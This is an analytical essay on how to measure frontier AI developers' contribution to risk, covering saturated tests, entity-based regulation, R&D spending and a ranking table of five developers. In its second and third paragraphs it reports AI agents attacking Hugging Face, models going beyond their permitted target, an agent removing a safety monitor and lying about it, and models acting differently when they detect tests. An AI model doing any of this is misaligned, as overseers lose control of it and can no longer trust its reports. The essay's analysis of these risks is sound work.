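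Models quickly reach the maximum score on these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A second model with the same score might be equally dangerous or far more so, and the test could not distinguish them.

Other tests measure what a model tends to do, which compute and capability indices don't. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48 percent of cases, while Astra, a newer and more capable model, did so in none.

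The zero is hard to trust, however. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, The Vanguard USA reports. OpenAI designed the test itself, in response to one known incident, so a model could pass it and still misbehave in some other way. Pachocki also expects future models to recognise more often when they are being tested, and current auditing methods to work less well. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could make its developer's contribution to risk look smaller than it is.

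Developers can run these tests before release, and outsiders can repeat them if they get access to the models, sometimes including versions without safeguards. The results don't give each developer's share of the risk. If three developers' models can help make a known weapon and two others' can't, the test separates the two groups but doesn't show how to divide the risk among the three. That would require estimates of how many people might misuse each model and how well each company's safeguards work.

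Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a developer's choices determine much of the risk. Whether somebody can use a model for a cyberattack depends on its safeguards and how the developer tests them, and whether people lose control of it depends partly on how carefully the developer trained it. As the head of an AI company that presents itself as careful, he has reason to stress conduct over capability. But his argument applies to perplexity and capability indices as much as to compute.

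### Looking at the company instead of the model

In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed entity-based regulation, which would apply to companies rather than individual models. It would cover any company that spent more than a set amount on AI research and development, regardless of how much compute went into any one model. They argue that some of the most serious risks come from how a company behaves as a whole. For instance, thieves might steal its research secrets, or it might use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing anything. A rule that applies only to models above a compute threshold can miss both risks.

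Anthropic's proposed test of $1 billion a year in R&D spending, an alternative to its revenue test, uses the same idea. Both would cover a company like Cedar, with its ten small training runs, but not a small company that cheaply copied a leader's model. A spending test therefore works best alongside a test of the models themselves.

R&D spending has a natural zero, so a company that spends $8 billion spends twice as much as one that spends $4 billion, and shares of the total are easy to calculate. Auditors already check the accounts of listed companies. The figures also exist before a particular model is released, though an annual report may be a year out of date.

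As a measure of risk, however, R&D spending has most of the flaws of training compute and some others. Companies pay different prices for chips. Salaries count as R&D, so a company that pays its researchers twice as much would appear to create more risk. Google and Meta don't publish separate accounts for their laboratories. Ball and Ramakrishnan use spending to decide which companies to regulate, and errors of this size hardly matter for that purpose when the leading companies spend many times the threshold.

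Once a regulator is looking at a company, it can ask about conduct directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements that developers could report: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The compute measurement resembles Dean and Larsen's proposal. The oversight measurement is more novel because it concerns a precaution. A developer that let its agents act without oversight would do worse on it even if its compute had not changed. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor these numbers. Without such checks, the public would have to rely on each company's description of its own oversight.

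### How the leading developers compare

The table ranks the same five developers by three measures. Fleet figures are for the end of 2025, and R&D compute spending is for that year. The capability column uses the Artificial Analysis index for late November 2026 and, where marked, the 2025 scale of Ho and colleagues. Dashes mark missing data.

| Developer | Compute fleet (million H100e) | Capability index | R&D compute spending |
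|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1st (1.74) | Level with Anthropic at 62, behind it at the highest setting; 2.65 on the 2025 scale | 1st of two ($8 billion) |
| Google DeepMind | 2nd (1.58) | – | – (perhaps slightly more R&D chips than OpenAI) |
| Anthropic | 3rd (1.19) | 1st at the highest setting | 2nd of two ($4.1 billion) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 4th (1.00) | – | – |
| SpaceXAI | 5th (0.64) | Below OpenAI (2.51 on the 2025 scale) | – |

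The rankings by compute and by capability differ most clearly for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had 59 percent of the two companies' combined chips and 66 percent of their combined R&D compute spending, but Anthropic's best model was at least as capable by late 2026. Some of this difference arises because the figures are from different dates. But Anthropic was on course to spend only 58 percent as much as OpenAI in 2026, so it seems either to have used its compute more efficiently or to have put a larger share of it into its best models.

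The order of OpenAI and DeepMind may also depend on whether they are ranked by total fleet compute or R&D compute. SpaceXAI ranks below OpenAI on both fleet compute and the 2025 capability scale, but would rank first by the size of its largest known training run.
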